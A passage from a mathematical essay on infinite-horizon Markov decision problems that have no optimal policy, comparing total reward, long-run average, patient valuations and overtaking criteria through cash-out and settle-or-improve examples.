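Now suppose that each wait costs 0.01. The benchmark rule stops at date 100, so an optimal policy exists. Waiting from date 9 to date 10 raises the payment by 1/90, which is more than the charge, but waiting from date 10 to date 11 raises it by only 1/110. The agent should therefore cash out at date 10, for a total of 0.9 minus nine charges, or 0.81. Any positive charge produces a best date. For a small charge c, that date is close to 1/√c, much as a discount factor γ close to 1 gives a date near 1/√(1 − γ).

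### A button that always pays 1

An agent can also wait for ever in a problem that has optimal policies. Suppose that a button pays 1 whenever the agent presses it, but works only once. Pressing it at date 1, date 7 or date 1,000,000 brings a total of 1, so all these policies are optimal. The Bellman equation is

V(n) = max{1, V(n + 1)},

and the true value is 1 at every date.

At every date, pressing the button now and waiting once more before pressing give the same total. An agent that breaks ties by pressing gets 1 immediately, while one that breaks ties by waiting never presses and gets 0. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help in the main cash-out problem, because there waiting once more before pressing always gives a strictly larger total.

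Settling ties at random helps only if the agent is likely enough to press. An agent that presses with probability 1/2 at each date will eventually press with probability 1, so its expected total is 1. Now suppose it presses with probability 1/4 at date 1, 1/9 at date 2, 1/16 at date 3 and so on. The chance that it never presses is the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, which is 1/2. Its expected total is then 1/2, even though every action it takes is thrifty.

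Hordijk proves that if a problem covered by the theory has an optimal policy, it has one that is stationary. The button pays the same on every date, so we can describe the state as "not yet pressed". There are then only two stationary policies without randomisation, pressing at once and never pressing, and pressing at once is optimal.

Like the cash-out equation, the button's equation holds for any constant value of at least 1. The LessWrong post *optional stopping* describes the same difficulty in a game where a player can keep betting one unit on a fair coin and stop whenever they like. The Bellman equation for that game reduces to V = max{0, V}, which holds for every nonnegative V.

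### The tripling coin game

Waiting carries no risk in the cash-out problem or the button problem. *Triple or nothing paradox*, an online discussion, describes a game in which continuing is risky. A player starts with $1 and can bet all their money on a fair coin as many times as they like. Heads triples the money, and tails loses everything and ends the game.

A player who plans to stop after n tosses has a 1 in 2^n chance of leaving with 3^n dollars, so the plan has an expected value of 1.5^n dollars. A ten-toss plan is worth about $57.67, although the player has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving with the $59,049 payoff. A twenty-toss plan is worth about $3,325, with a survival chance of less than one in a million. The expected value grows without limit as n increases, so total reward has no finite supremum, as in the cash-out problem with r(n) = g^n and g = 1.5.

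A player who never stops will, with probability one, eventually throw tails and leave with nothing, so their expected total is 0. One contributor to the discussion asserts that this policy has infinite expected value, apparently because the plans for n tosses have expected values that tend to infinity. But a player who follows one of those plans gets paid only because they stop, which the player who never stops does not do.

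A player holding s dollars can leave with s, or toss once more and then leave, which is worth 1.5s, so tossing looks better at every stage. Another contributor points out that this calculation assumes the player will stop after the next toss, but a player who reasons this way at every stage never stops. The contributor recommends comparing whole rules instead. Always betting is worth 0, betting once is worth $1.50, betting twice $2.25, and so on. This comparison rules out never stopping, but doesn't determine how many times to bet.

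Several contributors reply that nobody values money in proportion to its amount. Suppose the utility of s dollars is s/(s + 10), which is always below 1. Then a player with $3 should toss again, because the utility of $3 is 0.231 and a 50% chance of $9 has an expected utility of 0.237. A player with $9 should stop, because the utility of $9 is 0.474 and a 50% chance of $27 has an expected utility of 0.365.

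A player whose utility has an upper limit, and who gets zero utility from having nothing, will eventually stop. Another toss can never be worth more than half the limit, and after enough wins the player's current winnings are worth more than that. Limiting utility solves the problem only because the toss is risky. In the main cash-out problem, every payment is below 1, yet waiting is always better.

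### Near-optimal policies

If no policy is optimal, an agent might look for a simple one that is nearly optimal. One such policy is to wait before date 100 and cash out immediately if the date is 100 or later. This policy is stationary because the date is part of the state, and it gets at least 99 per cent of the value from every starting date.

Blackwell's 1967 paper gives an example in which no stationary policy comes close to the value from every state, if we measure the shortfall in absolute terms. In Peerzada's summary, an agent at stage n can collect a total of 2^n − 1 or take a gamble. With probability 1/2 it moves to stage n + 1, and otherwise it gets nothing. If it gambles k times and then collects, the expected total is 2^n − 2^(−k), so the value at stage n is 2^n. A deterministic stationary policy either never collects and earns 0, or collects at some stage and falls short of the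 value there by exactly 1, so no such policy comes within 1/2 of the value from every stage.

The shortfall matters less if we measure it as a percentage. An agent that gambles until stage 7 and collects at any stage from then on gets at least 127/128 of the value, or more than 99 per cent, from every stage. Ornstein (1969) proved a more general result in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*. If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, no reward is negative and every state has a finite value, then for any ε above 0 some stationary policy obtains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the value from every state.

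Hordijk gives a related example with the same gamble, except that collecting at stage n brings (1 − 1/n)2^n, while the value is still 2^n. By collecting, the agent gives up 2^n/n, which is 2 at stages 1 and 2, about 2.7 at stage 3 and about 102 at stage 10. If it refuses to give up more than one unit at any decision, it never collects. If it instead accepts a loss of up to 10 per cent of the current value, it can collect at stage 10.

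Ornstein's theorem also covers problems of maximising the probability of reaching a target. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) notes that these can be treated as reward problems, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose a climber has one attempt at a summit, and an attempt on day n succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n. The climber's chance of success then equals the total reward in the main cash-out problem. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) confirms that a single decision-maker with infinitely many states may have no optimal strategy for reaching a target, but can get within any ε of the best chance without randomising or remembering the past.

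For stopping problems like these, Flesch and colleagues prove that stopping as soon as the available payoff is within ε of the value is near-optimal. In the main cash-out problem, the rule is to cash out at the first date n ≥ 1/ε. The result does not determine how small ε should be, which is a separate question about how an agent should choose when no time is best. The tripling coin game has no near-optimal policies in this sense, because its value is infinite and every plan to stop after a fixed number of tosses has a finite expected value.

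### Why total reward can't choose a level in settle-or-improve

Total reward has the opposite problem in settle-or-improve, where too many policies are best. An agent that settles for good at level 2 gets 1/2 in every later period, so its total reward is infinite. Settling at level 3 or level 1,000 also gives an infinite total, so all these policies tie for best, even though the agent gets 0.999 per period at level 1,000.

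Policies that rarely bring a reward can also tie with them. An agent that settles only at dates 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and improves at all other dates, gets six rewards in its first million periods, each below 1. An agent that settles for good at level 2 gets a total of 499,999.5 over the same periods. But both agents' total reward over all periods is infinite.

Total reward does rule out never acting, which brings 0. It also rules out settling only finitely many times, which brings a finite total. The Bellman equation is less help. At level i it is

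V(i) = max{1 − 1/i + V(i), V(i + 1)},

and V is infinite at every level. Settling and improving therefore always tie, and an agent that breaks ties by improving never settles.

These policies do differ in their running totals. After 100 periods, an agent that settles permanently at level 2 has earned 49.5, and one that settles permanently at level 10 has earned 81.9. The gap then widens by 0.4 every period, but an agent that compares only the infinite sums has no reason to prefer level 10.

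## What does long-run average reward say?

An agent that settles at level 10 earns more per period than one that settles at level 2, although both have an infinite total. Average reward measures this difference. Over the first n periods, the running average of a payoff stream is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n,

and the long-run average is the limit of this number as n grows. If the rewards depend on chance, their expected values take their place. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the criterion to Howard, who turned to it in 1960 because total reward can be infinite.

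The running average does not always have a limit. Suppose a stream pays 1 at date 1, 0 at dates 2 and 3, 1 at dates 4 to 7, 0 at dates 8 to 15, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The running average climbs to about 2/3 by the end of each block of ones and falls back to 1/3 by the end of each block of zeros, so it never converges. A cautious agent can use the lower limit, which is the lowest value the running average keeps returning to, here 1/3. An optimistic agent could use the upper limit, 2/3. Yu (2021), in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, defines both versions for costs instead of rewards. When the two limits differ, we use the lower one for rewards.

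### Every date averages zero in the cash-out problem

In the cash-out problem the agent receives a single payment, which contributes less to its average reward as time passes. In the main version, an agent that cashes out at date 1,000 has an average reward of about 0.001 at that date and about 0.000001 after a million periods. Its long-run average is 0, the same as if it had never cashed out.

The long-run average is 0 however large the payment is. With r(n) = 2^n, cashing out at date 30 pays more than a billion, but after two billion periods the average is down to about 0.5, and it continues to fall towards 0. All dates therefore tie with each other and with never acting, so the criterion allows the agent to wait for ever but doesn't require it.

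Random stopping is an exception when r(n) = 2^n. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at each date and cashes out on the first head. It collects 2^n at date n with probability 1/2^n, so its expected reward is 1 at every date, and the average of these expected rewards is also 1. But the agent will cash out at some date with probability one, and from then on its actual running average falls towards 0. Yu also defines criteria that first take the long-run average of each possible history and then take the expectation. By that measure the coin-tossing agent gets 0, like all the others.

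### A policy that reaches the supremum in settle-or-improve

Average reward is more useful in settle-or-improve. An agent that settles for good at level i gets nothing for i − 1 periods and then 1 − 1/i in every period. The early zeros matter less over time, so its average approaches 1 − 1/i. At level 10, the average is 0.819 after 100 periods and 0.899 after 10,000, approaching 0.9. Higher levels therefore rank above lower ones, and never settling ranks last with 0. The agent that settles only at dates 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also averages 0, although total reward ranked it equal to the other agents with infinite totals.

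Without randomisation, a stationary policy either settles at one level for ever or never settles. Its average is 1 − 1/i or 0, so it cannot reach the supremum of 1. Xia and colleagues give a policy that does reach it. The agent collects i times at level i, then improves once and does the same at the next level. Its rewards are

0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, 3/4, …

At level i the agent collects i rewards of 1 − 1/i, which add up to i − 1. It spends i + 1 periods there, including the one in which it improves. By the time it has finished level k, its total reward is

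0 + 1 + 2 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2,

and the number of periods is

2 + 3 + 4 + … + (k + 1) = k(k + 3)/2.

Dividing the first by the second gives an average of (k − 1)/(k + 3).

| Levels finished | Periods | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 45 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 4,950 | 0.961 |
| 1,000 | 501,500 | 499,500 | 0.996 |

The average does not dip below these values between one level and the next. At level k + 1 the agent first collects rewards above its average so far, and the single 0 that follows leaves the average at k/(k + 4), which is still higher than when the level began. The long-run average is therefore 1. Every reward is below 1, so no policy can do better.

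The policy works because the agent improves ever more rarely. At level i it spends one period in i + 1 on improving, and this share shrinks towards zero. If it collected only nine times at every level, it would spend one period in ten on improving, and its average would approach 0.9. Collecting i² or 2^i times at level i also gives an average of 1, so the average-reward criterion ranks these policies equal to the original. Their running totals differ, however, and the overtaking criterion compares those totals.

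It is also essential that settling is not final. If settling bound the agent to that level forever, a deterministic policy would average either 1 − 1/i or 0, and a randomised policy would average only a weighted average of these values, so no policy, randomised or not, would be best.

An agent that follows Xia and colleagues' policy has to know how often it has already collected at its current level. It can work this out from the date, because the policy follows a fixed schedule. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, study how much memory agents need in problems with infinitely many states. One aim they consider is to maximise the probability that the lower limit of the running average is at least 0. For this aim and two related ones, agents need no memory in some cases, but in others they need a count of the periods so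 far, a running total of the rewards, or both.

Chance can replace memory in settle-or-improve. Suppose that in each period at level i the agent settles with probability i/(i + 1) and otherwise improves. On average it then settles i times before moving on. Its expected reward per period at level i is

i/(i + 1) × (1 − 1/i) = (i − 1)/(i + 1),

which approaches 1 as the level rises, and with probability one the agent eventually passes every level. Its long-run average is therefore 1, even though the rule depends only on the current level.

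This substitution is not always possible. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, describe a problem in which an optimal policy that changes over time is better than every stationary policy. Yu adds that with infinitely many states, even a nearly optimal stationary policy may not exist.

### A million idle periods

Settling at level 1 gives a reward of 1 − 1/1 = 0, so an agent that stays there is idle. Suppose it stays there for a million periods, then starts to collect and improve as Xia and colleagues describe. When it finishes level 1,000, its average is 0.333, whereas an agent that started at once had an average of 0.996 when it finished that level. When the late starter finishes level 10,000, its average is 0.980. Its long-run average is 1, so the criterion ranks the two agents equally.

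The idle agent stays about a million units behind forever, but the average divides this gap by an ever larger number of periods, so its effect shrinks to zero. A billion idle periods would also leave the long-run average unchanged. *Average Optimality in Nonhomogeneous Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2011) raises the same concern about solutions that make poor decisions at first and good ones only later.

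An agent that has already been idle for a million periods can wait another million, and then another, without lowering its long-run average reward. But if it always postpones, it averages 0.

Infinitely many idle stretches can also leave the average unchanged, if they are rare enough. Suppose an agent stops collecting to improve once around date 10, twice around date 100, three times around date 1,000, and so on. Its average is still 1, even though the stretches without reward keep getting longer.

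Yu proposes a stricter criterion that would penalise this agent. In terms of rewards, we find the lowest average over all stretches of n periods, wherever they begin, and then let n grow. This agent has stretches of every length without any reward, so its lowest average is 0 for every n. The agent that collects i times at level i without interruptions still gets 1. But the stricter criterion still does not penalise a bad start. An agent that idles for the first million periods and then follows the same policy also gets 1, because the idle periods barely lower the average once n is much larger than a million.

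### Why there is no best level

Xia and colleagues' theorem guarantees a best stationary policy if the space of policies is compact and value is continuous. To prove it, we take a sequence of policies whose averages approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some policy, and by continuity that policy's average equals the supremum.

In settle-or-improve the last step fails, because policies that settle later and later converge to never settling, where value drops to 0.

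The argument does work in the cost version of the problem, where staying at level i costs 1/i per period and improving is free. If two policies agree on the first k levels, either both settle at the same one of those levels and have the same average cost, or both improve past level k and each has a cost of less than 1/k per period from then on. In either case, their average costs differ by less than 1/k, which approaches zero as k grows. Value is therefore continuous, which is why the limit policy, always improving, is optimal here.

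Measuring the distance between policies by their agreement on early levels suits problems in which remote states matter little. Xia and colleagues' main application is a queue, where the operator decides how many servers to switch on for each number of waiting customers. A stable queue is very rarely extremely long, so two policies that differ only for extremely long queues have nearly the same average cost. In settle-or-improve, however, an agent that does not settle early spends almost all its time at remote levels, so its average depends entirely on what it does there.

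The same discontinuity causes trouble for an agent that uses discounting to find a policy with high average reward. For each discount factor γ, the best policy settles near level 1/√(1 − γ). As γ approaches 1, these policies converge to the policy that never settles, which has the lowest average reward.

Ross's *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* gives a condition under which such a limit is safe. Along some sequence of discount factors approaching 1, the optimal discounted values of any two starting states must differ by no more than some fixed number. Settle-or-improve violates this condition. With γ = 0.99, starting at a very high level is worth almost 100 and starting at level 1 is worth about 82, a gap of about 18. With γ = 0.9999, the values are almost 10,000 and about 9,802, a gap of about 198. The gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

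Ross shows that the condition holds if discount-optimal agents return to one particular state within a bounded expected time, wherever they start. A factory that regularly replaces a worn machine with a new one meets this requirement, but an agent in settle-or-improve can't go back to level 1.

### When discounting and averaging disagree

If the numbers of states and actions are finite, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average. Dewanto and Gallagher present the expansion that explains this. For γ close to 1, the discounted value of a stationary policy is

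average reward/(1 − γ) + a correction that stays bounded.

As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so any difference in average reward eventually outweighs the corrections. A policy with a lower average than another therefore can't stay optimal.

When there are infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not be average-optimal. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, constructed an example with bounded rewards and finitely many actions, and gave conditions under which this cannot happen. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, added a criterion due to Veinott, which averages the expected total rewards for longer and longer lifetimes. It agrees with Blackwell's criterion in finite problems. With infinitely many states, the two can disagree, and a policy that is optimal by either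 one may not have the highest long-run average reward.

Blackwell optimality and long-run average reward can disagree about the stream with doubling blocks of ones and zeros. Suppose an agent chooses once between this stream and a constant reward of 0.4. We multiply discounted values by 1 − γ to compare them with averages, so the constant reward is worth 0.4. For γ close to 1, the doubling stream is worth about 0.5, because discounting spreads its weight smoothly over several blocks, so choosing it is Blackwell-optimal. But the lower limit of its running average is only 1/3, so an agent that maximizes the long-run average prefers the constant reward.

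The criteria can also disagree when every running average converges. In an example from Ross's report, an agent pays 1 per period until it takes a break. If it takes the break after n periods, the next n periods are free, but it then pays 2 per period forever. The long-run average cost is 1 if the agent never takes the break and 2 if it takes the break at any date.

An agent that discounts always takes the break, because it can wait until the higher payments are too far away to matter much. With γ = 0.99, it is best to pay for 138 periods first, which gives a discounted cost of 87.5, compared with 100 for never taking the break. A more patient agent pays for longer first but still takes the break. Every discount-optimal policy therefore has an average cost of 2, however close γ is to 1.

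An agent with a finite lifetime of N periods does best to take the break halfway through, so that its lifetime ends before the higher payments begin. It pays N/2 in total, or 1/2 per period. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the lowest discounted cost multiplied by 1 − γ approaches 7/8. The lowest long-run average cost is 1. So we can't find the best long-run average here by solving the problem for very long lifetimes or very patient agents. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* reports an example by Lehrer and Sorin in which these three numbers also all differ.

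### Other criteria that ignore every finite stretch

The long-run average is not the only way to give finite stretches no weight. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, describes a whole family of criteria, called valuations, which assign a number to every bounded payoff stream. They satisfy three conditions:

- A constant reward of 1 has the value 1.
- The value of the sum of two streams is the sum of their values.
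- If the running total of one stream is never behind that of another, its value is at least as high. Neyman calls this the time value of money principle.

A valuation is patient if it assigns the value 1 to every stream whose reward is 0 for a finite number of periods and 1 from then on.

Neyman proves that every patient valuation lies between the lower and upper limits of the running average, so all patient valuations agree when the running average converges. They give 0 to cashing out at any date, 1 − 1/i to settling at level i, and 1 to collecting i times at each level i. They can differ only on streams whose running average doesn't converge, such as the one with doubling blocks, where some patient valuation gives 1/3 and another 2/3.

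All patient valuations rank the reward stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on equal to receiving nothing, because its running average approaches 0. This is harder to accept than the million idle periods, because every reward is positive and the total is infinite.

Neyman shows that patient valuations are the only ones in the family that never change when we rearrange the rewards of finitely many dates. An agent that shares Ramsey's view that all dates deserve equal treatment, and wants to use a valuation from this family, must therefore accept such ties. Otherwise it has to rank streams without giving them numerical values.

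In problems with finitely many states and actions, a single stationary policy without randomisation is optimal for all patient valuations. This is Neyman's result, and *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Any Blackwell-optimal policy has this property, and the proof relies on Blackwell's theorem that finite problems have such a policy. Settle-or-improve has no Blackwell-optimal policy, and no stationary policy without randomisation is optimal there for any patient valuation.

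Neyman's more general theorem also requires finitely many states. It covers all valuations, patient or not, and guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal for a given valuation and for all sufficiently similar ones. Averages over very long finite lifetimes count as similar to a patient valuation. In Ross's problem with the break, never taking the break gives the lowest long-run average cost, but over any long finite lifetime the average cost is twice the minimum for that lifetime. Taking the break doubles the lowest long-run average cost, so no policy is nearly optimal for both the long-run average and the averages over long finite lifetimes.

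Flesch and colleagues drop the time value of money principle and ask whether a finite problem still has an optimal policy. They weight dates with an aggregation charge, which assigns a weight to every set of dates. Each single date has weight 0, the set of all dates has weight 1, and if two sets share no dates, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights. An agent's payoff is the weighted average of its expected rewards.

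Their counterexample has only three states. At each odd date, the agent chooses between getting 1 now and 0 at the next date, or 0 now and 1 at the next date. Half of the charge depends on how often the agent gets 1 at odd dates. The other half puts all of its weight on the even dates, but also all of it on the multiples of 4, all of it on the multiples of 8, and so on for every power of 2.

The agent can collect the second half in full by choosing the later reward only before multiples of 4, which gives a payoff of 3/4. Choosing it only before multiples of 8 gives 7/8, and only before multiples of 1,024 gives 1,023/1,024. Choosing the later reward less often is always better, but an agent that never chooses it loses the whole second half and gets 1/2. Flesch and colleagues prove that no policy, randomised or not, reaches 1. If the criterion is strange enough, three states can produce the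 kind of drop that settle-or-improve produces with infinitely many levels.

A less contrived criterion can also turn a finite problem into a procrastination problem. In another of the paper's examples, an agent gets 1 in every period until it moves to a second state. It gets 0 in the period of the move and 3/2 in every period after that. The criterion gives weight 1/2 each to discounted reward and long-run average reward. The discounted part uses γ = 1/2 and the same per-period scale as before, and it is highest if the agent never moves. The average part is higher if the agent moves, but it is the same whenever the move happens.

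Together they make moving better than never moving, but moving later is always better still. Moving at date n is worth 5/4 − 1/2^(n + 2), which is 1.125 at date 1 and 1.219 at date 3, while never moving is worth 1. Neyman thinks such mixtures are useful for problems like global warming, where both the foreseeable and the distant future matter. The general theorem applies to them, but it guarantees only a nearly optimal policy. In this example, moving at date 10 is within 0.00025 of the supremum, 5/4.

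## Does the overtaking criterion find a best policy?

In settle-or-improve, an agent that idles for a million periods before it starts to collect and improve can have the same long-run average as one that starts at once, but its running total stays about a million behind. The overtaking criterion compares running totals, or expected running totals if the rewards depend on chance. One payoff stream overtakes another if, from some date on, its total is ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. The agent that starts at once therefore overtakes the one that idles.

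In *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, Jonsson (2020) in effect counts one stream as at least as good as another if, for every ε > 0, its running total is never more than ε behind the other's from some date on. Two streams tie if the gap between their running totals shrinks to zero.

A policy is overtaking-optimal if it is at least as good as every rival. It is maximal if no rival overtakes it. Every overtaking-optimal policy is maximal, but a maximal policy may have rivals that are neither better nor worse, because the running totals keep crossing. Jonsson notes that studies of economic growth have often used maximality, the weaker test.

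Some definitions of overtaking count any lead, even one that shrinks towards zero. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) uses such a definition for agents that try to reach a target. In its example, one plan has a 50 per cent chance of success in every period. The other repeats a three-period cycle with chances of 0, 87.5 per cent and 0. The steady plan's cumulative chance of success is ahead after one period (50 per cent to 0), behind after two (75 per cent to 87.5 per cent) and level after three. The gap keeps changing sign as it shrinks, so neither plan overtakes the other under this definition. Under Jonsson's condition, the two plans tie. The difference between definitions does not affect our two procrastination problems, because the leads that matter there stay constant or grow.

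### Why economists adopted the criterion

Others besides Ramsey rejected discounting on ethical grounds. Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, quote Arthur Pigou's remark that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and Robert Solow's view that society ought to act as if its rate of pure time preference were zero. But without discounting, wellbeing summed over an endless future is usually infinite, so we can't use the sums to decide which plan is better.

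Ramsey's solution was to add up how far each moment falls short of "bliss", the highest attainable level of wellbeing, and to minimise the total. This does not work in settle-or-improve, because every policy has an infinite total shortfall. If we take bliss to be 1, an agent that settles for good at level i falls short by 1/i in every later period, and an agent that keeps improving falls short by 1 each time it improves. Both shortfalls add up to infinity.

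The overtaking criterion needs no such benchmark. Khalifa and Hurcan (2011) credit it to Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, who proposed it in 1965. They report that Gale in 1967 and Brock in 1970 proved that optimal growth paths exist under it. The criterion treats all dates equally, because swapping the rewards of two dates changes the running total only between those dates.

For a reason unrelated to fairness, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest the overtaking criterion for an agent that knows it will face a decision problem for a long time, but not how long. If one policy overtakes another, it is better for every lifetime beyond a certain length, so the agent can choose between them without knowing the exact length.

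### Later dates overtake earlier ones

In the main cash-out problem, an agent that cashes out at date 11 gets 1/110 more than one that cashes out at date 10, so its running total is ahead by that amount from date 11 onwards. Likewise, in every version of the problem, cashing out at any date overtakes cashing out at the date before.

Acting at any date from 2 onwards also overtakes never acting. The ranking is therefore the same as under total reward, as it must be whenever the totals are finite. No plan is maximal, because acting one date later overtakes acting at any given date. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised plan in the main version has an expected total below 1, and acting at some date gives a higher total.

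In settle-or-improve, the overtaking criterion can tell apart the levels that total reward ranks equally. Suppose an agent at level n either settles there for good, or improves once and then settles for good. Improving costs it 1 − 1/n in the current period and gains it 1/(n(n + 1)) in every later period. After k later periods it has made up the cost if

k/(n(n + 1)) = (n − 1)/n,

which gives k = (n − 1)(n + 1) = n² − 1. From then on the agent that improved is ahead, and its lead grows without limit.

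| Level n | Cost of improving | Gain per later period | Later periods to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 1/110 | 99 |
| 100 | 99/100 | 1/10,100 | 9,999 |
| 1,000 | 999/1,000 | 1/1,001,000 | 999,999 |

A discounting agent eventually stops improving because all its later periods together have only a limited weight. The overtaking criterion gives every later period full weight, so the agent always has enough periods ahead to make up for any loss from improving. A critic could object that this places too much of the burden on the early periods. At level 1,000, the agent has to wait almost a million periods to recover a loss of less than one unit, and the criterion still ranks improving higher.

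### Improving first

No policy that settles permanently at one level is maximal, because a policy that settles one level higher overtakes it. But an agent can keep moving up. Xia and colleagues' policy does this, collecting i times at each level i, and reaches the highest possible average.

The overtaking criterion can compare Xia and colleagues' policy, which collects i times at each level i, with others that have the same average. For example, an agent that collects i² times at each level i also averages 1 in the long run. After 5,150 periods, it has a total of about 4,817, while an agent following Xia and colleagues' policy has 4,950. The agent that collects i² times stays too long at low levels, and its shortfall eventually exceeds any fixed amount, so Xia and colleagues' policy overtakes it.

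But other policies overtake Xia and colleagues' policy in turn. Suppose that a policy collects s times at level i and then improves. A rival improves first and then collects s times at level i + 1. Both take s + 1 periods and finish at level i + 1, and from there the rival can copy the original policy exactly. The rival has collected s rewards of 1 − 1/(i + 1) instead of s rewards of 1 − 1/i, so it is ahead by

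s/(i(i + 1)),

and it keeps this lead for ever.

At level 2, Xia and colleagues' policy collects 1/2 twice and then improves, so its rewards are 1/2, 1/2, 0. Improving first gives 0, 2/3, 2/3, a total gain of 1/3. The new policy then collects three more times at level 3, as the original policy does there, which makes five in a row. Improving before all five gains another 5/12. Each such change produces a policy that overtakes the previous one, but an agent that makes the change at every level keeps improving and never collects anything.

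We can now see that no policy is maximal. Leaving randomisation aside, there are three cases:

- The agent collects at some level and later leaves it. Improving before it collects there would have been better.
- The agent settles for good at the first level where it collects. Settling one level higher would have been better.
- The agent never collects. Settling at level 2 would have been better.

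The same changes work for a randomised policy, because they eventually put the agent ahead in every run where it collects at that level.

### When neither stream overtakes the other

The overtaking criterion can also fail because it can't rank two streams. Jonsson gives an example adapted from Denardo and Miller (1968). An agent chooses once between the streams

2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

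where c is a fixed number. At odd dates the running total of the stream that starts with 2 is ahead by 2 − c, and at even dates it is behind by c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead changes hands at every date, so neither stream overtakes the other. There is no overtaking-optimal choice, but both choices are maximal. In the procrastination problems, by contrast, even the weaker test rules out every policy.

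Both streams have a long-run average reward of 1 whatever c is, so an agent that uses this criterion is indifferent between them even if c is a million. The average overtaking criterion, which Jonsson traces to Veinott, is better because it averages the lead itself over time. The lead of the stream that starts with 2 alternates between 2 − c and −c, which average 1 − c. That stream is therefore better if c is below 1, worse if c is above 1, and equally good if c is 1.

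The tie at c = 1 also makes sense if we treat the stream that starts with c as the other stream delayed by one period, with c as payment for the delay. Under what Jonsson calls the compensation principle, the right payment for a one-period delay is the stream's long-run average, which is 1 here. In the cash-out problem every stream averages 0, so an agent needs no compensation for waiting a period, and any increase in the cash-out payment makes waiting worthwhile.

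Averaging the leads doesn't produce a best policy in either procrastination problem. If the lead is constant, as between two cash-out dates or when an agent improves before it collects, its average approaches the same constant. If the lead grows without limit, as between settling at level 11 and settling at level 10, its average does too. In general, a stream that overtakes another is also ahead on average.

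A problem can lack an overtaking-optimal policy even without regular alternation. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999) describes a problem with random moves and no regular cycle that has no such policy, even among stationary ones.

### Policies that are not always behind

In *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017) study a test close to maximality. A policy passes if, for each rival, it is level or ahead at infinitely many dates. Both choices in Denardo and Miller's example pass if c is between 0 and 2.

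The test is easy to pass. In one of Flesch and colleagues' examples, an agent can either receive 0 for ever or alternate between gaining 1 and losing 1. Alternating gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, so it is never behind and is ahead half the time. Receiving 0 for ever still passes the test, because the two totals are equal at every even date. Under average overtaking, alternating is better because its average lead is 1/2.

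Flesch and colleagues prove that some stationary policy meets the overtaking criterion if there are finitely many states and actions and nothing depends on chance. If chance plays a part, there may be no such policy. Settle-or-improve involves no chance but has infinitely many levels, and no policy meets the criterion there, because for every policy there is another that is ahead of it from some date on.

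One step in their proof requires the number of states to be finite. They first adjust the rewards so that the best long-run average is 0, then consider loops, which are sequences of moves that return the agent to a state it has already visited. A finite problem has only finitely many loops without repeated states, so every such loop that loses anything loses at least some fixed amount. In settle-or-improve, we make the same adjustment by subtracting 1 from every reward. Collecting once at level i is then a loop that loses 1/i. This loss approaches 0 as i grows, so whichever loop the agent repeats, another at a higher level loses less.

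### Could another criterion do better?

Jonsson asks which criteria without discounting can produce optimal policies, and starts from five conditions on how an agent ranks streams. The ranking may leave some pairs unranked, but it must be transitive, meaning that if one stream is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

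1. If a stream is higher at some date and never lower, it is better.
2. Swapping the rewards of two dates makes no difference.
3. Suppose we replace all rewards after date n with 0 in two streams. If one of them is then better for every n from some point on, it is at least as good without the replacement.
4. Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.
5. Adding the same stream to two streams doesn't change their ranking.

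The overtaking and average overtaking criteria satisfy all five conditions. Average reward violates the condition that higher streams are better, because it ignores improvements at finitely many dates. Discounting violates the condition about swapping dates.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Jonsson proves that if a policy is best among stationary policies under some ranking that satisfies the five conditions, it is also best among them under average overtaking. Average overtaking always has a best stationary policy in such problems. If a ranking that satisfies the five conditions also satisfies a continuity condition and compares every pair of streams that stationary policies produce, it agrees with average overtaking on every such pair. So an agent that accepts these conditions has little reason to look for another criterion in finite problems.

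In the cash-out problem, no policy is best under any transitive ranking that treats dates equally and ranks higher streams above lower ones. Cashing out at date 10 pays 0.9 at that date and nothing at any other. By the swapping condition, this is exactly as good as a stream that pays 0.9 at date 11 and nothing else. Cashing out at date 11 is better because it pays 10/11 at that date. The same argument applies to every date, and never acting is worse than cashing out at date 2. An agent can have a best policy only by giving up one of these conditions, as it does by discounting or by taking the long-run average.

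The argument for settle-or-improve is similar. If an agent collects s times at level i and then improves, we can swap rewards until the 0 comes first. Improving first is better because it gives higher rewards at the s dates that follow. To compare settling for good at two different levels, we need all five conditions, which together imply that a stream with a higher long-run average is always better. Settling one level higher is therefore always better, so no ranking that meets the five conditions can pick a best policy without randomisation.

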